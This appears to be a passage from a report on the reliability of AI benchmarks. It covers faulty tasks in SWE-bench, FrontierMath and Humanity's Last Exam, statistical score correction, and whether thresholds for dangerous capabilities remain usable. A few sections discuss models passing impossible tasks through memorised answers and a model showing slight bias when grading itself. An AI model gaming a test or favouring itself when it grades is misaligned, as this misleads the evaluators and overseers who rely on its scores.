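The 59.4% applies only to the tasks the engineers rechecked. It can't be applied to the whole benchmark because faulty tasks are more common among those that strong models fail. At least 82 of all 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty, and the true number could be higher because the engineers didn't recheck the other 362. Because o3 solved those consistently, their tests must accept at least one solution, but they may also accept wrong ones. Yu and colleagues had already found 26 tasks in the benchmark whose tests were too weak to catch mistakes.

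Independent mistakes by the annotators would produce a fault rate far below 16%. In the worked example with three annotators, removing every task that any of them objected to left 3% of the remaining tasks faulty. With the same figures, the rate would reach 16% only if about a quarter of all faults looked normal to every annotator. A stricter standard for tasks in 2026 probably doesn't explain the difference. In 2024, an annotator could remove a task because its tests might reject some reasonable solutions, whereas OpenAI describes the 82 faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

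If no honest solution can pass those 82 tasks, the benchmark's ceiling is 83.6%. The best score at the time, 80.9%, was already 97% of that, which would explain why progress had slowed.

### What does a score above the ceiling mean?

Models soon scored well above 83.6%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five runs. A table in R&D World (2026), compiled from developers' documents, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% and Claude Fable 5, its public version, at 95.0%. Even a model that solved all 418 other tasks would need to pass many of the faulty ones to score this high.

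| Model | Score | Tasks passed | Fewest faulty tasks it can have passed, out of 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 470 | about 52 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 475 | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | about 478 | about 60 |

Memorisation probably explains some of these passes, as it seems to have done when GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. When Anthropic added back the tasks that a Claude model might have memorised, Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed about the same, while the pass rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell. Anthropic acknowledged that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. Greater skill could also produce this pattern.

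The ceiling is also less firm than it seems, because a narrow test rejects some correct solutions but still passes a model that happens to choose one it accepts. If the 82 faulty tasks rejected half of all correct solutions, the ceiling would be about 92%. For a model to score 95.5% honestly, they could reject no more than about 27%. A model that knows a project's habits well will often make the same choices as the project's programmers, and some of the tasks may be easier to pass than the engineers thought.

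The score alone isn't enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. The 1.6-point gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 amounts to eight tasks, and all eight could be faulty. A developer can still conclude from such scores that both models are good at fixing this kind of bug, but the gap is poor evidence of which is better.

### FrontierMath: from one problem in 18 to 42%

FrontierMath answers can be difficult to check, even though a mathematics problem usually has one right answer. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 consists of research-level problems. A model submits a short program that returns its answer and receives one point or nothing, so a mistake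 in the reference answer can decide whether the model gets the point.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, they went through blind peer review, and a second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. That puts the rate of wrong answers at about 6%, but with such a small sample, the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 1% to 19%.

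On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right but promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. It published the corrected benchmark on June 12.

| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
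| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

Altogether, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. At that rate, about 15 of the 35 problems in the earlier second review would have been faulty. That review found two wrong answers. If missing assumptions also count as errors, and each was in a different problem, it found eight faulty problems. The comparison is rough because the 35 problems may not have been typical, but it suggests that a second expert reading caught at most about half of the faults.

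The AI's count of about 117 faulty problems in May rose to 147 in June after human review, which might have been expected to lower it by discarding false alarms. Around 30 of the faulty problems therefore can't have been among those first flagged. Epoch AI didn't explain in its announcements whether people or further AI checks found them.

The audit raised every model's score but left the rankings similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which describes the errors as "small but critical." Fable 5 led on the new version of FrontierMath, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% and 38% on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Because these are different models, the gap between their scores doesn't measure the size of the correction.

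If no model could earn the point on a faulty problem, the old scores on Tiers 1 to 3 could not have exceeded about 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would then mean that it had solved almost nine in ten of the sound problems. The true share is probably lower, because a model can sometimes give the expected answer even when the problem omits an assumption. But anyone unaware of the faults would have concluded from the 50% that the model could not yet solve half of these problems.

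### SWE-Bench Pro: agents and engineers review the same tasks

OpenAI had AI agents and people separately review the same SWE-Bench Pro tasks. An automatic filter first examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken.

In one review, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's programming system, investigated each of the 286 tasks several times. The agents could read the project's files, run its tests and study how models had failed. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and made the final judgement.

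In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task after training on the types of fault and borderline cases. They first formed their own view from the description, the tests and the reference solution. They could then read the AI's analysis and the models' attempts before choosing a label and rating the severity. OpenAI investigated further when the engineers disagreed or weren't confident.

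| | AI agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Tasks labelled mainly as having tests that check too little | about 30 | about 69 |

The engineers' and agents' choices of fault category overlapped in 74% of cases. OpenAI also says that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. The engineers counted only 249 of the 286 tasks as broken, so "flagged" probably refers to the 200 that the agents judged broken in their review. If so, the engineers confirmed all 200 and added 49, which means the agents raised no false alarms and missed about a fifth of the broken tasks.

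Two features of the design favour the agents and may make this result look more impressive than it is. The researcher could discard the agents' mistakes before anyone counted them. The engineers could also read the AI's analysis before choosing a label, so an engineer who was unsure about a task may have accepted the AI's conclusion.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which falls between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the estimate assumes that nearly all of them are sound. If 5% of them were broken, that would add 22 broken tasks and raise the estimate by three percentage points. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks would have shown roughly how many broken ones the filter missed.

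### How can a model score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken?

The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 75 broken ones.

Tests that check too little explain much of this. OpenAI counts a task with such tests as broken because an incomplete solution can pass, but this fault raises scores instead of lowering them. By the engineers' count, about 69 tasks mainly had this fault, which leaves 180 that could stop a correct solution from passing. If those 180 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 75.4%. The agents' lower counts give a maximum of 76.7%. Both maximums are closer to 80.3% than 70% is, but a score of 80.3% still includes between 26 and 36 more passes than they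 allow. As with SWE-bench Verified, models may have remembered what a test expected, or chosen the one solution that a narrow test accepts.

The two kinds of fault can offset each other in the total score. Suppose the 180 tasks reject half of all correct solutions and the other 69 accept anything. A model that could solve about 91% of the tasks would then score 80.3%. With a different mix of faults, the same score could overstate the model's ability. A developer therefore needs to know how many faults lower the score and how many raise it, which a single percentage of broken tasks doesn't show.

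An independent auditor had judged 15% to 24% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figure of 30% is higher mostly because it includes tasks with weak tests, which are solvable. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two reviews give 23% and 25%, near the top of the auditor's range.

When OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after the audit, it advised developers to examine their results carefully and named no replacement. It called for experienced software developers to write new benchmarks specifically to test models, instead of adapting tasks from old code changes.

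### Why do experts miss so many faults?

The most common fault in the re-audit of SWE-bench Verified was a test that requires unstated details of the code. When one programmer overlooks this fault, others with similar training tend to overlook it too. OpenAI also had better evidence by 2026. In 2024, the best systems solved only about 20% of SWE-bench, and a failed attempt was usually just a wrong solution. Stronger models more often produce a working solution that the tests reject, as they did on the SymPy task, whose tests covered three separate issues. Such a solution gives the reviewer an example of the fault, which a reviewer in 2024 would have had to imagine. OpenAI observes that these flaws are easier to detect than they were a short time ago.

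A mathematician checking a problem that would take days to solve is unlikely to solve it independently. Following the author's solution line by line is quicker and will catch a slip in the algebra, but it is less likely to catch a missing assumption, because the author's argument relies on that assumption and seems to work.

Seeing the reference answer may also make reviewers less critical, an effect known as anchoring. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro saw the original fix before judging a task, as the 2024 annotators had. OpenAI didn't compare them with engineers who hadn't seen it, so the size of any effect is unknown. The reviewers still judged 249 tasks broken, so anchoring can't have kept them from noticing most of the faults, though they could also consult failed attempts at the tasks, which may have helped.

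### How many of an AI reviewer's flags are right?

An AI reviewer is less useful if people have to spend time dismissing its false alarms. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, measured this for eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They gave 48,662 questions to ten models and flagged a question when at least half of the models with a readable answer agreed on an answer other than the official one. This produced 1,140 flags.

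GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the flagged questions against authoritative sources, such as government databases of software flaws and the documents that define internet standards. It could also return a verdict of "uncertain".

| GPT-5.4's verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The official answer is wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| The official answer is right | 653 | 65.4% |
| The official answer and the models' answer are both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
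| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

One of the simple, real errors is in a question that asks for the total length of an internet data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The official answer is 60 bytes, but the correct total is 52 bytes.

Disagreement among models is a reason to check an official answer, but changing the answers to match the models would have corrected 238 and made 653 wrong. GPT-5.4's searches were much more reliable than the models' vote. Two people checked a sample of 50 of its verdicts and confirmed 46. Two of the other four were wrong, and the cited sources couldn't settle the remaining two.

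Some of the 238 errors are debatable. One question asks for the severity rating of a flaw that attackers can use to make a device unavailable. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists two ratings for it. The benchmark's answer matches the database's own rating, which also counts damage to the confidentiality and integrity of data. GPT-5.4 chose the other rating, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, because the flaw's description mentions only loss of availability. That reading is sensible, but the benchmark's answer also has an official source.

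The 23.8% is the share of checked flags that were right, not the share of all questions with wrong answers. GPT-5.4 identified 254 wrong answers, including the 16 where the models were wrong too, or about 0.5% of the 48,662 questions. The real share could be higher, because the method misses an error when the models disagree with each other or when most of them make the same mistake as the benchmark's builders.

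A flagged task in SWE-Bench Pro was much more likely to be broken, at 70% or 87%. The filter used on that benchmark examined the tests and the failed attempts instead of just counting votes. Faults were also more common in SWE-Bench Pro, and, as with the detector of copied answers, flags are more often right when the problem being flagged is common. A developer therefore can't apply one benchmark's false-alarm figures to another.

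Flags can save work even when most of them are wrong. In the cybersecurity audit, about one in four of the flagged questions checked had a wrong official answer. If 2% of all the official answers were wrong, finding one by checking questions at random would take about 50 checks.

### Faults that reading the tasks won't reveal

Berriche and colleagues also found large errors in the software that ran the questions and scored the replies. When they tested GPT-5.4 on a benchmark called SecEval, all 2,189 requests failed because the software limited answers to five tokens and the service hosting the model rejected any limit below 16. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3% because the grader found a few letters in the error messages that happened to match the right options. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

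On another test, Google's Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions. Both were correct, and the grader ignored the other 998 replies, so it reported a score of 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions, the score is 0.2%.

Experts could approve every question in these benchmarks without noticing either fault. A tester would probably question a score of 0.3% or 100%, but smaller distortions are easier to accept. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, under the standard time limits. It scored 92.1% with the maintainers' latest corrections and a four-hour limit. Anthropic made both changes together, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from each.

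Such settings can also change rankings. When Berriche and colleagues ran all eight benchmarks under common settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Others might have chosen different settings, so the new rankings aren't necessarily correct.

### Should a model audit the tests used to judge it?

In the cybersecurity study, GPT-5.4 checked the official answers, graded the models' replies under the common settings, and was one of the ten models compared. To test for favouritism in the grading, Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade 437,508 stored replies from nine of the ten models. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of them. GPT-5.4 scored 0.22 percentage points higher when it graded itself than when Sonnet 4.6 graded it. Compared with Sonnet 4.6's grading, GPT-5.4's also raised the score of GPT-OSS, another OpenAI model, by 0.20 points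 and lowered that of Meta's Llama-3.3 by 0.21. These differences are too small to affect a risk decision.

Deciding that a fixed answer is wrong leaves more room for bias than comparing a reply with that answer, which leaves little. The only check on GPT-5.4 when it made those decisions was the human review of 50 verdicts.

An AI-assisted audit can also favour models through the choice of items to check, even if the reviewer is unbiased. OpenAI chose the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had trouble solving, and the cybersecurity audit flagged answers that models disagreed with. Both methods are good at finding faults that lower scores and poor at finding faults that raise them. In SWE-Bench Pro, the two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers gave as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

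Correcting only the faults that make models fail tends to bias scores upward. This bias is the safer one when a developer wants to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because scores that are too low give false reassurance. It is less desirable when the developer wants to advertise the model or needs an accurate estimate of its abilities. Having reviewers also examine a sample of the tasks that models passed would help correct it.

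FrontierMath raises the question of who controls the audit. The newsletter abvx reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped find many of the errors. OpenAI also funded the benchmark. Before the correction, it had access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Outsiders can see only the twelve public problems, so they have to trust Epoch AI's human review of the rest.

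The reviewer's identity matters less when others can check its evidence. If a model argues that a mathematical answer is wrong, a mathematician can check the derivation, which is often easier than finding the mistake. An engineer can run a solution that a test rejects to see whether it works, and anyone can look up the length of a packet. Deciding whether a programmer could reasonably have inferred an unstated requirement takes more judgement, and a model's preferences could affect that decision without leaving an obvious mistake for people to find.

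Another precaution is to involve models from different developers. Anthropic did this when it graded Mythos Preview's proofs for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The judges were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic used the lowest of their three scores, so a lenient judge couldn't raise the result. It acknowledged that two of the judges were its own models, but noted that Gemini found nothing wrong in 58 of the 60 solutions.

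An audit could adopt a similar rule and count a task as broken only if models from several developers agree. These models can still share a mistake, because they are trained on much of the same material. By GPT-5.4's count, the cybersecurity audit includes 653 questions on which at least half of the models that gave a readable answer gave the same wrong answer.

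## What should be done once faults are found?

A developer who learns that a benchmark is faulty can correct the model's score, repair or remove the faulty tasks, or stop using the benchmark. Correcting the score is quickest and doesn't require finding every fault, so it suits a developer with one decision to make. Repairing the benchmark takes much longer but helps everyone who uses it afterwards. It makes sense to stop using the benchmark when even a repaired version would not measure the ability in question.

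### Correcting a score from a sample

Suppose a model passes 300 of 500 tasks, a score of 60%. Reviewers draw 60 of the passes and 60 of the failures at random and judge each solution for themselves.

| | Graded as passed | Graded as failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 200 |
| Solutions checked | 60 | 60 |
| Correct, according to the reviewers | 54 (90%) | 15 (25%) |
| Estimated correct solutions in the whole group | 270 | 50 |

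The reviewers found 6 passes that the model didn't deserve and 15 failures that were correct. The corrected score weights the two groups by their size:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.64, or 64%

Another sample would give a slightly different figure. To see how different, let w be a group's share of the benchmark, N its number of tasks, n the number checked, and r the share of those that were correct. Each group adds approximately

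w² × (1 − n/N) × r(1 − r)/n

to the variance of the corrected score. The term in brackets falls to zero once reviewers have checked the whole group. Here the two groups add up to 0.00078, which gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points and a 95% interval from roughly 58% to 70%. A developer arguing that the model falls short of a threshold should compare the threshold with the upper end. Halving the width of the interval would take about 140 checks in each group, more than half the benchmark.

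*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) sets out this kind of estimate for answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. The models were often overconfident, but that doesn't bias the estimate, because confidence only determines an answer's group. Choi and colleagues tested the method on a large set of multiple-choice questions where GPT-5.5's accuracy was known to be 80.54%. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.5 points when they spread the checks in proportion to group size, and 4.6 points when they checked the same number of answers from each group. Equal numbers work well in the example above because the failures, though fewer, are more mixed.

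The estimate depends on random selection. If the reviewers had picked the 120 solutions by hand, they would know only that 69 were correct and 51 wrong. The other 380 could all be wrong or all be correct, so the true score could lie anywhere from 14% to 90%.

This takes little time compared with most of the work described so far. Oliva and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's labels on SWE-bench took an average of 27 minutes each. At that rate, 120 checks would take 54 hours.

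The result applies only to the model whose solutions the reviewers read. Suppose a weaker model scores 40% on the same benchmark. Reusing the 90% and 25% from the first audit would give it a corrected score of 51%, which is far too high, because a weaker model's failures include fewer correct solutions. The grader's error rates are a better basis. In the example it rejected 50 of 320 correct solutions (a = 15.6%) and accepted 30 of 180 wrong ones (b = 16.7%). Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

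p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b)

which puts the weaker model at about 34%. Even that assumes the grader treats both models' mistakes alike, so a fresh sample is safer.

Having a language model check all the solutions, and using people only to measure how often it is wrong, may not save labour. Choi and colleagues compared this approach with human checking alone for 56 pairings of a judge with a tested model. Even under favourable assumptions, the judge reduced the number of human checks in only 6 pairings, and in none on a second benchmark that includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have taken about four times as many human checks as having people read the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right on about 80% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate without catching any errors.

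*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from NAAIMES, a network whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample, and using the same criteria and graders for every model in a comparison. A tester who corrects one model's score should therefore correct the other models' scores too.

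### Why checking only the failures misleads

If the reviewers in the example had checked only failures, they would have raised the score to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%. Such an audit can't lower the score, because it can only turn failures into passes. Checking only passes would have lowered the score to 54%. Both results are further from the fully corrected 64% than the original 60% is, so either partial audit would have made the score less accurate.

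Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when they confirm the true diagnosis for only some patients, and the test's results influence which ones. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, an article on evidence in laboratory medicine, gives the example of "discrepant testing", in which a laboratory rechecks mainly the samples on which two tests disagree. An audit that checks only the questions where models disagree with the answer key has the same design.

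Estimates of how many tasks are faulty can go wrong in the same way, because flagged tasks aren't typical of the whole benchmark. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, 23.8% of the checked flags were right, while *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) reports up to 84% for another flagging method tested on nine benchmarks. The higher figure means that an expert following those flags would waste less time, not that the nine benchmarks had more faults.

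To estimate the fault rate of a whole benchmark, someone has to check a random sample as well. *SALUS* (2026) describes a tool that audits benchmarks for database queries, including BIRD. Its developers labelled 200 random tasks from one version of BIRD by hand and found that the tool flagged 91% of the faulty tasks and 11% of the sound ones. If it flags a share f of the full benchmark, the estimated share of faulty tasks is

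(f − 0.11) / (0.91 − 0.11)

which has the same form as the correction for a score. The result was about 39%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 45%. For a version that BIRD's own team had updated in November 2025, the estimate was 37%, with an interval from 30% to 43%. The update may have removed only a small part of the errors.

### Impossible tasks have to come out

Regrading a solution works only if the task has a right answer. Suppose 50 of the 200 failures in the example were on tasks that nobody could solve, such as a geometry problem with its figure missing. The reviewers would confirm that the model hadn't solved them, and the tasks would still count against it. Removing those tasks would raise the score from 64% (320 of 500) to 71% (320 of 450). Reviewers therefore need a third verdict, besides "correct" and "wrong", for tasks with no valid answer.

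Passes on tasks that can't be solved from the information given should be removed as well. One Omni-MATH problem asks for the smallest positive whole number that doesn't appear in any problem set at a particular 2023 contest. Nobody could work that out without the question papers, but Ballon and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave the expected number and the judge marked it correct. Regrading wouldn't remove that pass, because the answer is right.

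Some tasks that look impossible only need missing information restored or a different grader. Ballon and colleagues had a mathematician go through all 4,428 problems twice. They edited 647, restoring figures and other information where they could find it. They tagged 247 as unsuitable for grading by final answer and only 25 for deletion. Of those 247, 115 ask for a proof, and their reference answer may be just a phrase such as "Yes, proven". A model can solve such a problem, but a person or a grader that reads the proof has to check it.

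Even this cleaning missed some faults. When mathematicians later examined 100 answers on which two judging models disagreed, they found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers and 3 badly posed problems. Because they looked only at disagreements, this 14% fault rate is probably higher than the rate in the whole cleaned set.

### How HLE-Verified repaired an exam

The most complete account of a repair concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Zhai and colleagues worked through the exam in two stages and published HLE-Verified in February 2026.

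In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and the published reasoning separately. Several leading models also attempted each question, eight times per model. If strong models failed consistently, experts might look again for a missing condition or a wrong answer, but agreement among models didn't count as proof that an answer was right. Internal reviewers then weighed the evidence and accepted a question only if they had positive grounds to think that both its wording and its answer were sound, because they considered letting in a faulty question worse than losing a good one.

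In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable, and models suggested other repairs. The internal experts chose among the proposals or combined them, making as few changes as possible and trying to preserve what each question tested. One repaired medical question describes a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The repair corrected the location of the damage from another part of the brainstem to the midbrain, where the nerve begins.

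The team classed 668 questions as sound, 1,143 as repaired and 689 as uncertain. Another version of the paper gives 641 sound and 1,170 repaired, so 27 questions changed category between versions.

The table shows results on the text-only questions, averaged over five runs. The last two columns cover questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, verified | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, verified |
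|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained about 38 points on the changed questions and 10 overall, which implies that the changed questions make up about a quarter of the text questions. Many of the 1,143 repairs must therefore have corrected only the published reasoning, which doesn't affect a score, so fewer than 1,143 questions had led to unfair scores.

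All the authors work for Alibaba, which builds the Qwen models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, a smaller gain than four of the other six models made, so the results show no obvious favouritism. The team released the repaired questions with notes on each change so that outsiders can check the repairs.

### What can go wrong in a repair

The changed questions became surprisingly easy for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on them but 29% on the whole verified exam, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 19 points to 9.

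An innocent explanation is that some of them were easy questions that looked hard only because a wrong answer key made models fail them.

The repair process could also have produced this pattern. When Zhai and colleagues asked a model to propose a corrected answer, they showed it answers that models had given earlier. If several models had made the same mistake, that mistake could have been proposed as the new answer, and every model that made it would have gained a point if experts accepted it. Expert review reduces this risk, but an expert shown a plausible answer may not work out their own. Specialists could check how often this happened by answering a sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer.

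Leaving out questions that nobody could settle can also raise models' scores, because those questions may be the hardest. It also changes the mix of subjects. Among the questions that failed the first check, the team could usually decide whether the answers in mathematics and biology were right, but in physics, engineering and the humanities, between two thirds and three quarters of these answers remained uncertain. Removing the uncertain questions would therefore increase the share of mathematics and biology in the exam. OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench had a similar side effect, removing most of the longest tasks.

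A correction can change the skill being tested even when the new answer is defensible. One computing question concerns a method in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asks what fraction of the pieces would be accepted if one model did both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because the hardware runs slightly different calculations for the two jobs and the results don't match perfectly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory. Someone who had run such a system might still prefer the first answer, so the correction shifts the question from testing practical experience to testing knowledge of the theory.

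Repairs by language models alone look riskier. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to correct questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and gave them a list of the writing flaws in each question. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models introduced new flaws into 56% to 68% of the questions. These figures are rough because the researchers used the same error-prone toolkit to find flaws in the original questions and the rewrites.

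People revising published benchmarks have also introduced new faults. MMLU-Pro made an older multiple-choice test harder by adding wrong options written by a language model. In one question about how much an element's atomic number changes during radioactive decay, the correct answer is "zero", but one of the added "wrong" options is "does not change". Scores fell on that question, as intended, but only because models had to guess which of two correct answers would be marked right. Balepur and colleagues' toolkit detected extra correct options in 22% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 10% in the original test.

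Dropping flawed questions avoids introducing new errors but can change the ranking. When Balepur and colleagues removed questions with at least two writing flaws from 12 benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first among ten models and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random moved each model by only one place. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) notes that the dropped questions may also have differed in subject or difficulty, so the flaws may not explain the change in rank. It recommends comparing each question with its repaired version, keeping the same range of topics, and retesting every model. HLE-Verified largely allows the question-by-question comparison and the retesting, so its results are more informative than a comparison with a test shortened by dropping questions.

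Repairing a benchmark can change how models rank, and such a change doesn't mean the repair failed. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, an article on the same project as the 2025 paper, reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on a set of school mathematics problems after revision. The original benchmark had faults such as a grader that could reject "$4.00" when the listed answer was "4".

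### Keeping old scores and thresholds usable

After a benchmark is repaired, a developer can't compare new scores with the old threshold. Suppose a company had decided to add safeguards to any model that scored at least 35% on the original Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 24.9% on that version but 36.4% on the repaired one, HLE-Verified, so it would cross the threshold even though the model hadn't changed. Judging by GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose original scores fell on either side of 35%, the equivalent threshold on HLE-Verified is about 44%.

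Testers can run several older models on both the original and corrected versions of a benchmark to estimate how scores on one convert to scores on the other, though the conversion becomes less reliable for models much stronger than the ones tested. They can also report a separate score on the unchanged tasks to allow comparison with earlier results.

Moving the old threshold may also preserve an old mistake. If a company chose 35% because it thought a model that solved 35% of valid questions would be dangerous, the threshold should stay at 35%, since the new exam measures that ability more directly. DeepSeek-V3.2 would then have been over the threshold all along. If the company chose 35% because an earlier model with that score had proved harmless, the threshold should move with that model's new score. A developer can choose sensibly between these options only if someone recorded why the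 threshold was set at 35%.

Thresholds based on human performance need extra care, since faulty grading may have lowered the experts' scores too. Testers can re-mark the experts' saved answers if only the answer key has changed, but experts have to answer any reworded question again.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends showing a benchmark's version number wherever its name appears, and accompanying each change with a report that explains which parts remain valid and how to read earlier scores. Version numbers let readers see, for instance, that OpenAI used CVE-Bench 1.0 after the corrected version had come out.

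### When retirement is better

A high fault rate isn't enough reason to abandon a benchmark. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems and kept using the benchmark, since a mathematician can fix a wrong answer without rewriting the whole problem.

Contamination is harder to repair because fixing a test doesn't remove the answer from what a model has already learned. This is partly why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified instead of repairing it again. San Joaquin and colleagues think removing leaked tasks can sometimes be enough, but that works only if plenty of clean ones remain. They favour retiring the whole benchmark when its tasks no longer matter or rest on outdated assumptions, because correcting individual tasks wouldn't help.

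They would base the decision about mistaken answers on how common the mistakes are and where they occur. They cite an audit of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, that found errors in about 6.5% of all questions but in 57% of the virology questions it examined. A tester measuring general knowledge could keep the benchmark with a few corrections, but someone assessing biological risk should drop the virology section, even though the overall error rate looks acceptable.

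Saturation should be judged differently from other faults. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) notes that scores near the top may mean that models have mastered a well-defined task, in which case the benchmark has served its purpose. It recommends that builders decide in advance to revise or retire a benchmark once the leading systems are statistically indistinguishable. That point can come too late for a developer trying to rule out a danger, as it did with the biology tests on which models already outscore experts.

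Retiring a benchmark interrupts the record of progress and requires builders to write new tasks and testers to adopt them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that successive benchmarks often have different aims, so nobody can place their scores on one scale of difficulty. The replacement may also be no better, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw its support for SWE-Bench Pro.

San Joaquin and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to retire a benchmark on which their models look good. For tests of dangerous abilities, companies would instead be tempted to keep those on which their models look weak. San Joaquin and colleagues propose that outside bodies be able to retire benchmarks too. The European Union's AI Office, for example, could publish a list of tests that developers should no longer use for biological or other serious risks, with an appeals process. Companies would then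 have to update the documents for models already on sale.

Their proposal allows researchers to keep using retired benchmarks, and some would still be worth running. If a model has probably seen the answers and still fails fairly graded tasks, those failures are stronger evidence of inability than the same failures on new tasks, provided the testers have tried hard to get its best performance. Testers would learn very little from a high score on the same benchmark.

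## What checks should come before a risk decision, and are they made?

Developers usually have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can repair or replace a doubtful test. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. The system card, Anthropic's account of how it tested the model, describes several tests that the company no longer fully trusted and the decisions it made anyway.

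### Could Mythos 5.1 help make new weapons?

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 out of caution and judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2.

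The automated tests alone would not have supported that judgement. On the RNA task, which outside reviewers criticised for its small budget, Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people, both at predicting how sequences would behave and at designing new ones. In one of its eight attempts, it did better at prediction than the best person. It also passed Anthropic's threshold on a test about the shells of harmless viruses used in gene therapy. Anthropic regards such skills as necessary but far from sufficient for developing a new weapon, so its conclusion depends mainly on what people found when they worked with the model.

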